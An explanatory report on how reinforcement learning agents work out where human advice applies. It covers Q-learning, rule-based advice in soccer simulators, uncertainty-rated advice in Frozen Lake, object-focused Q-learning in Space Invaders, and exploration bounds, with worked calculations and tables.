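# How a learning agent works out where human advice applies

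## Human advice and the states it applies to

A person teaching someone to play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player steers a character called Mario past enemies and other obstacles, might say "Mario should jump on enemies." A human pupil needs no more than that. In *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2016) used this sentence to introduce a difficulty in teaching computer programs the same way. The advice names an action and a kind of object, but leaves out how far away the enemy should be, which side of Mario it should be on, and how fast Mario should be moving. People routinely leave out these details. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain the game, and none of them gave a number for distance, position or speed.

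The agents in this report are reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The idea of teaching programs by telling them things is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described an "Advice Taker" in 1959. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes the process that researchers settled on after McCarthy. The program receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, converts that into a form it can use, adds the result to what it already has, and judges how useful the advice was. Missing details such as distances and speeds cause trouble at the conversion into a usable form, because the agent has to act in a particular situation and the adviser has not said which situations the advice covers.

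### How the agent learns without advice

At every step the agent is in a state, which is a full description of its situation as the agent represents it. For a Mario agent, this could be a list of nearby objects with the horizontal and vertical distance to each. The agent takes an action, such as jumping or running right, then arrives in a new state and receives a reward. The reward is a number that the task's designers assigned to events in advance, such as a positive number for a coin and a negative one for an injury. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

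How the agent represents a state matters a good deal for advice. If the state description leaves out Mario's speed, the agent can't tell a fast approach to a chasm from a slow one, so it can't learn from practice that a jump works at one speed and fails at the other.

Since an action may pay off only much later, the agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. This estimate is the Q-value, written Q(s, a). In Q-learning, the standard method, the simplest agents store one Q-value for every pair of state and action in a table, and after each step they change a single entry:

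Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards its target.

Suppose an enemy stands two blocks to Mario's right and the entry for "jump right" is 0. The agent jumps, lands on the enemy and earns a reward of 10, and the best entry in the new state is 20. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the values that Krening and colleagues used, the target is 10 + 0.95 × 20 = 29 and the entry rises from 0 to 2.9. If the same thing happens again, the entry rises to 5.51, and after ten such jumps in total it is about 18.9. These updates don't change the entry for an enemy three blocks away.

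The agent also has to try actions that do not look good yet. The usual method is epsilon-greedy exploration, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes in its basic Q-learning algorithm. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. This can be very slow. With ε = 0.1 and eight possible actions, the agent will try the jump on about one in eighty visits to a state where another action has the highest Q-value.

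*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the table converges to the true optimal values with probability 1, given enough exploration and a suitable schedule of learning rates. Enough exploration means that the agent keeps returning to every action in every state, which it will not manage in a large game. The guarantee holds whatever policy the agent follows while learning, because the update uses the best entry in the next state, regardless of which action the agent takes there. A person can therefore choose some of the actions, and the agent still learns what those actions are worth.

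### Advice and other kinds of human input

Some kinds of teaching are tied more closely to a particular state than others, and reward is tied most closely. Each reward is for one action in one state, and the underlying reward function covers every state the agent can reach, so the agent doesn't have to work out where a reward applies.

Critique is a person's judgement of something the agent has just done. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a critic only needs to know whether the last action turned out well, not which action was right. But a yes or no carries one bit of information, while a recommendation of one action out of eight carries three. A critique applies to the state in which the agent acted, so the agent doesn't have to guess which state it applies to.

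In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. The record gives the agent actions only for the states the teacher visited, so the agent depends on how much of the game the teacher covered and how well the teacher played.

Unlike a demonstration, advice does not require the adviser to carry out the task, which is how Najar and Chetouani distinguish the two. They count critique as a form of advice. A narrower definition is more convenient for questions of scope. It limits advice to a person's recommendations of what to do, given in words, rules or pairs of objects and actions. A warning is advice about which action to avoid.

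Some advice, such as "jump now", makes sense only in the state in which the adviser gives it, because that state supplies what the words omit. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods in which a trainer advises the agent during learning have mostly used such advice in the current state and then discarded it. The trainer has to wait for the situation to recur and repeat the advice.

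"Mario should jump on enemies" is general advice, which the adviser can give before play begins. Najar and Chetouani describe general advice as self-sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information the agent needs to use it. A carefully written rule meets this description, but the Mario sentence, like many in ordinary speech, leaves out the conditions under which it applies.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and provides terms for the difference. Feedback can concern a whole recorded state or only some feature of it. It can concern behaviour the person observed or a hypothetical case, and it can apply to anything from one state to everything the agent does. Critique normally sits at the specific end of all these scales. A rule about enemies sits near the other end, as does the paper's example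 of telling a household robot not to walk over the carpet with a mop in its hand. Because the person who gives such a rule may never have seen the agent in the situation it covers, one sentence can replace a great many corrections, but its limits are hard to find.

### Intended scope and useful scope

"Where the advice applies" can mean two things. The intended scope of a piece of advice is the set of situations the adviser meant it to cover. The useful scope is the set of situations in which following it earns more reward than the agent's alternatives. Overgeneralisation means applying advice outside its intended scope, whether or not this reduces the agent's reward.

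A cleaning robot might be rewarded for the number of stains it removes. Its owner, thinking of the kitchen tiles, tells it to "use the strong cleaner on stains". The strong cleaner is also the robot's fastest way to remove stains from the oak table, but it strips the varnish. Because the reward function doesn't account for varnish damage, the table is inside the advice's useful scope but outside its intended scope.

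More practice will not teach this robot where its owner meant the advice to apply, because the Q-learning update uses only a reward, a next state and some stored Q-values. A second owner might say the same words and mean them to cover the table as well. If the two owners' robots make the same moves, they collect the same rewards and finish with the same Q-values, even though one is doing what its owner wanted and the other is damaging the table. The rewards would differ only if somebody had already put the owners' wishes into the reward function.

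The opposite mismatch also occurs, when advice covers states where following it does harm. Taken literally, advice to jump on enemies, with no exceptions, includes an enemy directly above Mario's head, where jumping injures him. Learning from reward corrects the advice there, and the adviser would presumably be glad. In a game such as Mario, the distinction between what the adviser wants and what earns reward rarely matters, because the adviser wants Mario to do well and the reward roughly measures that.

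Neither set of states has exact boundaries. An adviser may have no intention about a situation they never considered. The set where the advice is useful tends to shrink as the agent improves, since advice that beats a beginner's guesses may be worse than a practised player's policy. For people's preferences about what a chatbot writes, though, intention matters most. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) defines the cases where a model should leave a stored preference unused as those where the preference is irrelevant or inappropriate in the context, or would conflict with "the user's actual intent".

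Evidence about intention has to come from the person, and some of it is in the choice of words. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, tested this with a game about picking mushrooms, in which colour and pattern determine how good a mushroom is. A guide can give a tourist an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). They treat an instruction as a partial policy: it fixes the action in the patches where that mushroom grows and leaves the tourist to choose at random elsewhere. If the tourist will visit H patches in all, the value of an utterance to a helpful guide is

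U = (1/H) × U(present) + (1 − 1/H) × U(future)

where U(present) is the reward the tourist can expect in the patch in front of them and U(future) is the average over patches not yet seen. At H = 1 only the present patch counts. As H grows, so does the advantage of a description, which carries over to other patches.

People behaved much as the formula predicts. The 99 participants, who each advised 28 tourists, favoured instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A listener can therefore infer from an instruction that the guide was probably thinking of the present patch, and generalise from it more cautiously than from a description. Sumers and colleagues gave all 2,772 utterances to several simulated listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn in future patches. A listener that took the words literally scored 0.79. Two that assumed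 a fixed value of H scored 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred H from the utterance scored 0.94, compared with 0.93 for a listener given the true H.

So the form of a sentence carries information about how widely the speaker meant it to apply. The experimental conditions were favorable, however. Participants picked their utterances from drop-down menus, and each choice of mushroom was independent of the others. H also measures only how many future situations the guide had in mind, while a Mario agent or the robot with the strong cleaner needs to work out which ones.

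### Five ways to fix a scope

Researchers have gone about this in several ways, which divide the work differently between the person and the machine:

- The person states the scope, as when Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, told simulated soccer players to shoot if the distance to the goal was below 10 and the angle past the goalkeeper above 40.
- The learner tests the advice, as the Mario agents of Krening and colleagues did by trying it in every state they met and then going by the rewards.
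- The person adds exceptions, which in the system of Bignold and colleagues means writing a rule to separate the present case from the one that gave rise to the earlier advice.
- The person names the relevant features, as when the adviser in Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, picks "oxygen is low" out of everything true of a moment in a submarine game.
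- A language model infers the scope from the words, as when Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, had one turn "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" into sample requests inside and outside its reach.

The learner can test the advice to find the states where it is useful. The other methods are meant to find the states the person had in mind, and all but the last require the person to provide more than the original sentence.

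Inferring from words where advice applies takes the least effort from the adviser, but current language models do it unevenly. *PairPref* (2026) pairs a request where a stored preference belongs with one where it does not. When choosing among ready-made answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used the preference in 76.4% of the cases where it belonged and 11.5% of those where it did not. When writing its own answers, it used the preference for both requests in 88.7% of the pairs, compared with 71.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Instructing Opus 5 that a preference can be true of the user and still not apply to the request cut its use of the preference where it did not belong to 3.6% in the multiple-choice test. However, the same instruction also reduced use of the preference where it did belong in seven of the eight models tested.

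## Soccer agents given rules with a stated region

When advice includes the conditions for using it, the agent has much less to guess about where it applies. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, built an agent that accepts such advice while it learns. A person watches the agent and occasionally makes suggestions in a simple programming language. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, lecture slides on an earlier version of the system, gives a sample rule: if an enemy is near and to the west, and an obstacle is near and to the north, move east and then north.

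This agent computes Q-values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. The network takes in numbers describing the state and outputs one Q-value for each action. Hidden units between the inputs and outputs each add up their weighted inputs and become active if the total is high enough. To install the rule, the program adds a hidden unit whose weights make it active only when both conditions hold, and connects it to the output for moving east. A second new unit becomes active one step later if the first was active and the agent moved east, and it raises the Q-value of moving north. The language also allows loops, such as pushing and moving east while the agent is surrounded and has room to push.

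Once the rule is in the network, training can change its weights like any others. If the rule works badly when the obstacle is some way off, training can weaken the unit's connection to the action or change which inputs make the unit active. The agent can therefore end up applying the rule in a different region from the one the adviser gave it.

In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, Maclin and Shavlik (1994) tested the earlier version in a small video game. The agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid, collecting rewards and avoiding enemies, until an enemy caught it or 500 steps had passed. It trained for 1,000 episodes, received advice and trained for 2,000 more. An agent with no advice averaged a total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 episodes, according to Nandivada, and agents given one of four sets of advice averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. They improved most at what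 the advice was about. Advice on eliminating enemies raised the average number captured from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice on what to do when surrounded lengthened survival from 32.7 actions to 46.2. Giving the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000 made little difference to the final reward. In the 1996 paper, a second round of advice brought further gains.

In *Paper Review #5*, written for the same course as the slides, Gustafson (2000) doubted that the advice reduced the experience the agent needed, because every rule adds units and connections that the agent also has to train. The comparison at 3,000 episodes partly answers this objection, since the advised agents had earned more from the same amount of play. It doesn't show how long the unadvised agent would have taken to catch up.

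### From a soccer rule to an inequality

A later method keeps the adviser's region exactly as written. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, applied it to players in RoboCup, a soccer simulator. A player's state is a list of distances and angles, written x, and the player estimates the Q-value of each action *a* as a weighted sum of them:

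Q_a(x) = w_a · x + b_a

Here w_a holds one weight for each feature and b_a is a constant. A weighted sum can represent only straight-line relationships, so the program also divides each feature's range into overlapping intervals and adds a yes-or-no feature for each interval. Being 5 metres from the goal can then have a very different effect from being 10 metres away.

In the first form of this method, knowledge-based kernel regression, the adviser sets a minimum Q-value. A rule might be that if the player is within 15 metres of the centre of the goal, and the angle between the goal centre and the goalkeeper is at least 25 degrees, then the Q-value of shooting is at least 1. Someone who knows soccer can judge the distance and the angle, but has no way of knowing whether 1 is a high Q-value for this player. Maclin and colleagues therefore let the adviser say that one action is better than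 another:

Bx ≤ d ⇒ Qp(x) − Qn(x) ≥ β

If the state x meets the conditions Bx ≤ d, the Q-value of the preferred action p should exceed that of the other action n by at least β. Each row of the matrix B, with the matching entry of d, is one condition. For "within 15 metres and at an angle of at least 25 degrees, prefer shooting to passing", they are:

| Condition | Distance to goal centre | Angle to goalkeeper | All other features | d |
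|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 metres | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| At least 25 degrees | 0 | −1 | 0 | −25 |

The signs in the second row are negative because the formula only allows "at most" conditions, so an angle of at least 25 is written as a negated angle of at most −25. A player 12 metres out with an angle of 30 degrees is inside the region, since 12 ≤ 15 and −30 ≤ −25. At 20 degrees the second condition fails and the rule doesn't apply.

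The region contains infinitely many states, and the program can't check them one at a time. Instead it looks for a list u of numbers, none of them negative, with one number for each row of B, such that

Bᵀu = w_n − w_p and b_p − b_n − d · u ≥ β

If it finds one, the preference holds throughout the region. The first equation makes Qp(x) − Qn(x) equal to b_p − b_n − u · Bx. Bx is at most d inside the region, so the difference is at least b_p − b_n − u · d. The second condition keeps this lower bound at β or more.

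For the shooting rule, u has two entries. The lead of shooting over passing falls by u₁ for each extra metre and rises by u₂ for each extra degree. The lead is therefore smallest at the corner of the region, 15 metres out at 25 degrees, so one inequality at that corner is enough for the whole region.

Because of the zeros in the table, a rule that doesn't mention the time left in the game applies at every value of time left, including impossible ones such as minus a million seconds. If time had different weights for shooting and passing, some value of time left would reverse the preference. The exact version of the rule therefore forces the two weights to be equal, which an adviser might not expect. This restriction can be removed by adding rows to B that give the lowest and highest possible values of each unmentioned feature.

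### Letting the data override the rule

Advice from people is often wrong in places, so Maclin and colleagues did not make the inequality absolute. They added slack variables, which measure how far a solution misses each requirement, and a price for each miss. Torrey and colleagues summarise the quantity that the program minimises as

ModelSize + C × DataMisfit + μ × AdviceMisfit

ModelSize is the sum of the absolute weights, and minimising it keeps the model simple. DataMisfit is the gap between the model's Q-values and those calculated from games already played. AdviceMisfit is the total slack on the advice. If shots from 14 metres keep failing, a model that still gives them high Q-values fits the data badly, and at some point departing from the rule produces a lower objective value than following it.

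The penalty for departing from the advice also falls over time. Maclin and colleagues started with a penalty of 10 on mismatched weights and 100 on falling short of the required lead, and multiplied both by e^(−game/2500). The penalties fall to 37% of their starting values after 2,500 games, 1.8% after 10,000, and less than 0.005% after 25,000. This protects the players from bad advice in the long run, but correct advice loses its influence just as fast because the schedule depends only on the number of games.

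### The BreakAway experiment

Maclin and colleagues tested the method on BreakAway, a small part of a soccer match in which two attackers try to score against a goalkeeper. The game ends when an attacker scores, the goalkeeper gets the ball, the ball goes out of play or 10 seconds pass. Thirteen features describe the state: seven distances, five angles and the time left. The attacker with the ball can shoot, pass or move in one of four directions. A goal earns 2 points, while losing the ball or running out of time loses 1 point. Missed shots earn 0, so as not to discourage shooting. Attackers that choose actions at random score in fewer than 3% of games.

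One kind of learner received preference advice, one received advice about Q-values, and one received none. Each kind played 25,000 games in each of ten runs, and the program refitted the models from scratch every 100 games. Up to half of the examples used in each refit came from a uniform sample of all earlier games. By the end, the learners with preference advice were earning more per game than either of the others (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The penalties had almost vanished by then, so the remaining advantage probably came from the experience the advice had led the players to collect.

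The comparison with no advice is fairly convincing, because Maclin and colleagues tuned the setting C for the learner without advice but did not tune the advice penalties. The comparison between the two forms of advice is weaker, because the advice differed in content as well as form, and either could account for the result. The preference learner had two rules, one favouring a shot over the other five actions and one favouring a pass over the other five. The value learner had six rules, one for each action, including warnings against moving away from the goal or too far to either side.

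Torrey and colleagues give a better idea of how much experience such a rule saves. They gave the learner only a shooting rule, in a harder version of BreakAway with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. Without advice, the attackers took about 2,000 games to reach their final level, scoring in about half of their games. Attackers with the rule were significantly more likely to score until about game 1,750, after which the difference disappeared, so the rule sped up learning but didn't raise the final level.

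### When the region is wrong

Suppose shooting is the better choice only up to 12 metres. Shots from between 12 and 15 metres will gradually lower the estimated value of shooting there, and the slack variables let the model fit this evidence. The players may end up with the right policy, but slack changes only how strongly the advice binds, so B and d still contain 15. A new team given the same rule has to discover the same mistake.

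The rule can also affect choices outside its stated region. The inequality doesn't apply at 16 metres, but the weights that satisfy it at 15 metres are used all over the field. If shooting is valued 0.3 above passing at the corner of the region, and the gap shrinks by 0.1 per metre, shooting will still be valued higher at 17 metres. This is overgeneralisation even though the adviser stated the limit exactly. The yes-or-no features can reduce the gap sooner, but only after the players have enough experience from that distance.

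A rule's region also can't have holes or dents, because the rule's conditions are linear inequalities that must all hold at once. To say "shoot from within 15 metres, except when a teammate is unmarked in front of the goal", the adviser has to split the region into several pieces and write a rule for each.

The biggest demand on the adviser is to supply numbers. The five people who explained Super Mario Bros. gave none, and even specialists have no obvious way to choose them. Maclin and colleagues set the limits for shooting at 15 metres and 25 degrees, while a later rule from Torrey and colleagues, an overlapping group, used 10 and 40. Some of the difference may be due to the extra defender, and the later rule measures distance and angle to a particular part of the goal. But a player 12 metres out with an angle of 30 degrees is well inside the first region and outside the second. Maclin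 and colleagues tried only one set of limits, so their experiment does not show how much a poor choice would hurt the agent's performance.

Data from another game can supply some of the numbers. Torrey and colleagues had a program search the records of KeepAway, a game in which players try to keep the ball from their opponents, for conditions under which passing had a high Q-value. The program considered the 25 most informative cut-off points. One such rule is to pass to a teammate more than 14 away when the nearest opponent is closer than 7. The researchers then gave the rules as advice to BreakAway players, who kept a significant advantage until about game 2,750. A person still had to match the players in one game to those in the other. KeepAway has no shots at goal, so a person supplied the shooting advice and its limits, as before.

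### Advice about single states, with a stated uncertainty

An adviser who comments on one state at a time doesn't have to draw a region. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) developed a method for this that also attaches a degree of uncertainty to each piece of advice. They tested it on Frozen Lake, a game in which a vehicle must cross a grid of ice from one corner to the opposite corner without falling into a hole. The adviser rates a cell from −2, for a hole, to +2, for the goal. The program turns the rating and its uncertainty into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the cell is good, disbelief, and uncertainty. For example, a rating of −2 with an uncertainty of 0.5 becomes a belief of 0 and a disbelief of 0.5.

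The program then adjusts the agent's policy in the neighbouring cells. Before training, the agent takes each of its four moves with probability 0.25. For the move that leads into the hole, the program calculates the agreement between the policy and the advice (0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125) and the conflict between them (also 0.125). The move's new weight is the agreement divided by one minus the conflict, or 0.125 / 0.875 ≈ 0.143. The program then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so the agent moves towards the hole with probability 0.16 and in each other direction with probability 0.28. With an uncertainty of 1, the probabilities would stay at 0.25, and with an uncertainty of 0, the agent would initially never make that move.

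Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, ran the method on a grid of 144 cells, a fifth of them holes. In each run, the agent made 10,000 attempts and earned one point each time it reached the goal. Without advice, it averaged 698 points over 30 runs. The table gives the averages when a person rated some cells before training.

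| Stated uncertainty | Ratings for 10% of cells | Ratings for 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

About 14 ratings were enough for the agent to go from failing most attempts to succeeding on nearly all of them. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, the differences from the unadvised agent were not statistically significant. Since 3,489 is five times 698, individual runs must have varied widely.

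The adviser in this experiment was one of the two researchers and knew the whole map, so the advice was equally well informed whether its stated uncertainty was 0 or 0.8. The table therefore measures how much an agent loses by discounting good advice. Stating uncertainty is meant to limit the damage from bad advice, and testing that would require an adviser who gets some of the cells wrong.

In a somewhat more realistic setup in the 2024 paper, two people advised the agent from different corners of the grid, and the program treated each rating as less certain the farther the cell was from the adviser. When the advisers stood at the start and the goal and each rated 10% of the cells, the agent averaged 7,552 points, compared with 607 without advice. When they stood at the other two corners, it averaged 4,925. Distance serves as a rough limit on what each adviser knows, so neither had to give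 a numerical estimate of their own confidence.

Rating cells is practical on a board this small. But a BreakAway player's state consists of 13 continuous measurements, so the player will hardly ever be in exactly the same state twice, and a rating of one state would almost never be useful again.

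## Object-focused Q-learning and why objects and advice save experience

A state that describes less of the screen recurs more often. For example, a Mario agent will often have an enemy two blocks to its right, whatever else is on the screen. Cobo, Isbell and Thomaz built a learner that stores its experience one object at a time in *Object Focused Q-learning for Autonomous Agents* (2013), and Krening and colleagues later gave human advice to a learner of this kind.

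### A table for each class of object

The learner groups objects that behave alike into classes. In Space Invaders, where the player's ship shoots at enemies that drop bombs, the classes are enemies and bombs. Each object has its own reward, and the total reward is the sum of these rewards. Since objects in such games usually give rewards on contact, a program can often work out which object caused a change in score.

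The agent keeps one table of Q-values for each class of object. A row of the enemy table combines the agent's own state (the ship's horizontal position and the position of its bullet) with the state of a single enemy (its position and direction of movement). After every step, the agent applies the ordinary Q-learning update once for each object on the screen, so the enemy table gets twelve updates per step when twelve enemies are in view. The agent can chase one enemy and still learn about the other eleven, because Q-learning doesn't require it to follow the policy it is learning about.

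### The risk of ignoring an object

The tables may favour different actions for different objects, and the agent can take only one. The simplest rule is to take the action with the highest Q-value for any single object. In Space Invaders, an agent following this rule ignores the bombs, because some enemy always has a positive Q-value and a bomb never does.

The ordinary Q-values for bombs are also a poor measure of danger. They reflect what happens if the agent chooses well afterwards, so a bomb looks harmless as long as the ship can still dodge it. But by the time the ship has to dodge, another bomb may be in the way.

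Cobo and colleagues therefore added a second table for each class, which estimates what happens if the agent acts at random from the next step on. Writing s for the combined state of the agent and one object, the update is

Qᴿ(s, a) ← Qᴿ(s, a) + α [ r + γ × average of Qᴿ(s′, a′) over all actions a′ − Qᴿ(s, a) ]

The only difference from ordinary Q-learning is that an average replaces the maximum. Suppose a bomb will land in the ship's present column three moves from now, a hit costs 1,000 points, and the ship can move left, stay or move right. The ordinary Q-value is 0 for all three moves, because the ship can still get away. If the ship moves at random after this move, it has a 1 in 3 chance of being in that column when the bomb lands if it stays now, and a 2 in 9 chance if it moves aside. With γ = 0.99, the values in the second table are about −327 for staying and −218 for moving.

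Cobo and colleagues also considered assuming the worst possible play instead of random play. But under that assumption, a distant bomb would look as dangerous as a near one, because the worst possible player could run into either.

An action counts as safe if its value in the second table is above a threshold for every object on the screen. If the threshold for bombs is −250, the ship in the example has to move. Among the safe actions, the agent takes the one with the highest ordinary Q-value for any single object. If no action is safe, it chooses among all actions.

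The agent finds the thresholds by trial, one class at a time. It plays 100 games each with the current threshold, one 10% higher and one 10% lower, then keeps the best. The Q-values it uses to choose actions stay fixed during the comparison so that learning doesn't distort the scores.

### Why adding up Q-values misleads

Another way to account for the bombs is to add up each action's Q-values across all objects and take the action with the highest total. But each Q-value estimates the reward the agent would get if it went on to do what is best for that one object. The agent can't do this for several objects at once, so the total can include rewards that it cannot collect together. Researchers call this the illusion of control. In an example from Cobo and colleagues, summing leads the agent to a state where it expects a reward of 10, although the alternative is better.

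The same thing can stop the ship in Space Invaders from ever firing. The ship can have only one bullet on the screen at a time. Firing now is best for the nearest enemy, but saving the bullet is better for each of the others. Suppose that for the nearest enemy, firing is worth 5 points more than waiting, and for each of the other eleven, it is worth 1 point less. Waiting then leads by 6 points in total, and the same calculation gives the same answer at the next step.

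This doesn't happen if the agent follows the highest single Q-value instead. The enemy it can destroy soonest will normally still be its quickest target at the next step, so the ship keeps chasing it. Krening and colleagues, however, added Q-values across objects in Mario so that warnings could influence the choice, and their agent could therefore have the same problem.

### How much the objects save

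To estimate the saving, Cobo and colleagues used an earlier result that Q-learning needs on the order of n log n samples to get close to the best policy when there are n states. If m objects of different classes have k possible states each, a single table for the whole game has kᵐ states. The comparison is then

kᵐ log kᵐ samples for the joint table, against k log k for each class table.

With 4 objects of 18 states each, there are 18⁴ = 104,976 joint states but only 18 states per class. Using natural logarithms and ignoring constant factors, the agent needs about 1.2 million samples to learn over the joint states and about 52 to learn over one class. It has to update four tables at each step instead of one, but that is little extra work. If the four objects belong to the same class, each step provides four samples for one table, so the agent needs even less experience. Including the agent's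 own state multiplies both state counts by the same number.

The argument requires the objects to be independent, meaning that an object's next state and reward depend only on that object, the agent and the agent's action. This fails when, for example, one enemy stands directly behind another, because a bullet that hits the front one never reaches the one behind. The enemy table can't record this, so it mixes shots that get through with shots that don't. Cobo and colleagues acknowledged that their learner can't represent interactions between two objects other than the agent, and suggested looking for pairs whose behaviour is easier to predict together. A pair would have 18² = 324 states in the example, still far fewer than 104,976.

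The theorem is also limited to learning the tables. Cobo and colleagues had no similar result for the thresholds, though in their experiments the thresholds settled before the tables did. Even with accurate tables, the final choice among objects may not be the best one. The comparison is with a table that treats every joint state as unrelated to the rest, whereas a neural network can apply some of what it learns in one joint state to others.

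### Results in two games

Cobo and colleagues tested the learner on Space Invaders and on a simpler game, Normandy. In Normandy, the agent starts at the bottom of a 10-by-20 grid and has to collect two prizes from the top row, worth 100 points each. Two cannons fire bombs across its path, and a hit costs 100 points and ends the game. Their version of Space Invaders has twelve enemies worth 100 points each, and the agent loses 1,000 points if a bomb hits its ship or an enemy reaches the bottom.

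Averaged over ten runs, the object-focused learner did better than every alternative in both games, with a larger lead in Space Invaders. After 5 million games of Space Invaders, where destroying all twelve enemies is worth 1,200 before discounting, ordinary Q-learning with a joint table still had an average discounted reward below 250. But it converged within a million games on a 5-by-5 version of Normandy, so the size of the state space probably held it back.

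Summing Q-values came a close second in Normandy, where there are only two prizes and the agent heads for the nearer one, but did very badly in Space Invaders. The learner that followed the highest single Q-value used the same kind of class tables as the full method but had no risk thresholds, so its lower scores are good evidence that the thresholds help. The thresholds' starting values mattered little, since the bomb threshold ended up at the same value in single runs from several starting points.

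### The separate saving from advice

Smaller tables need fewer samples, but the agent still has to find the reward before it can learn anything about it. Suppose a reward requires five particular actions in a row, with six actions available at each step, and one mistake ends the attempt. Suppose also that the agent's Q-values currently favour a different action in each of the five states, perhaps because it has learned to pursue a small reward nearby.

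With ε = 0.15, the lowest exploration rate that Krening and colleagues used in Mario, the agent takes the right action at each step with probability 0.15 / 6 = 0.025. The chance of five in a row is 0.025⁵, or about 1 in 100 million. Fully random play would raise this to 1 in 6⁵, or 1 in 7,776. If the agent has correct advice and follows it on every non-random step, the chance is 0.85 + 0.025 = 0.875 at each step and 0.51 for all five.

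The figure of 1 in 100 million depends on the agent already preferring the wrong actions. If all its Q-values are equal and it breaks ties at random, its chance is 1 in 7,776. The figure of about one half depends on the advice being right at all five states. The table shows what happens when the advice is right at only some of them but the agent follows it at all five.

| States where the advice is right | Chance of reaching the reward |
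|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 68 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 2,388 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 84,000 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 0 of 5 | 1 in 102 million |

Each state where the advice is wrong divides the chance by 35. Advice that is wrong at two of the five states is still better than random play, but at three it is worse. So even modest overgeneralisation can remove most of the saving if the mistakes fall on the path to the reward. A sentence that names one action will cover all five steps only if they all call for that action.

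Reaching the reward once isn't enough either. If the Q-values start at zero, the first success changes only the entry for the fifth action, and the value takes four more successes to spread back to the first action. An agent with correct advice needs about ten attempts to succeed five times, so it should not drop the advice after its first success.

### When exploration is this hard

The arithmetic is an example of a more general bound. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) showed that the number of games their guarantee for epsilon-greedy learning requires grows, in the worst case, with (A/ε)ᴴ, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps in a game. For six actions, five steps and ε = 0.15, that factor is 40⁵, or 102.4 million.

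Many games are much easier than the worst case. As Dann and colleagues point out, the agent doesn't have to find the best policy all at once, only a better policy close to its current one. A trail of coins leading to the goal would let it improve a step at a time, and advice would then save much less experience.

Advice can help with the hard cases without being right about every action. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) described a task like a combination lock, with two actions at each of H steps, only one of which leads towards the reward. An epsilon-greedy agent whose Q-values start at zero needs at least 2ᴴ attempts on average to first reach the reward. Their method lets an existing policy, the guide, choose the opening actions. The learner takes over near the end at first, then earlier and earlier as it improves. With a suitable guide, the number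 of samples needed grows only polynomially with H. The guide has to reach the best policy's states fairly often, but it can choose bad actions there.

In *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, Golowich and Moitra (2021) studied how wrong advice affects regret, the reward a learner loses compared with playing perfectly throughout. Their learner starts with a predicted Q-value for every action in every state. The bound on regret normally grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, but with predictions it depends mainly on the pairs where the prediction is misleadingly high. If only one pair in a hundred is misleading, the bound falls by a factor of ten.

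This requires the prediction for the best action in each state to be at least its true value. The advice "Jump on enemies" doesn't supply such numbers, and a program that turned it into high predictions for jumping and low ones for everything else would break the condition wherever another action is better. Golowich and Moitra's method can still keep regret growing more slowly than the number of steps when the predictions are arbitrary, but only by giving up some of the gain from good predictions.

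### How much feedback in words can save

A teacher can also help while the agent is learning, by commenting on its actions. In 1991, Whitehead compared an unaided Q-learner with one whose critic sometimes told it whether its last action was right. If random moves take the agent away from the goal more often than towards it, the unaided learner's search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. With the critic, it grows at most in proportion to the number of states. Whitehead expected a further saving when neighbouring states share a best action, because a learner that generalises can apply a comment about one state to its neighbours. But a poor critic would make the policy worse.

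Verbal feedback can tell an agent more than whether it was right or wrong. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that never sees its reward and has to learn from verbal feedback alone. They measured the difficulty of learning with a quantity they called the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones.

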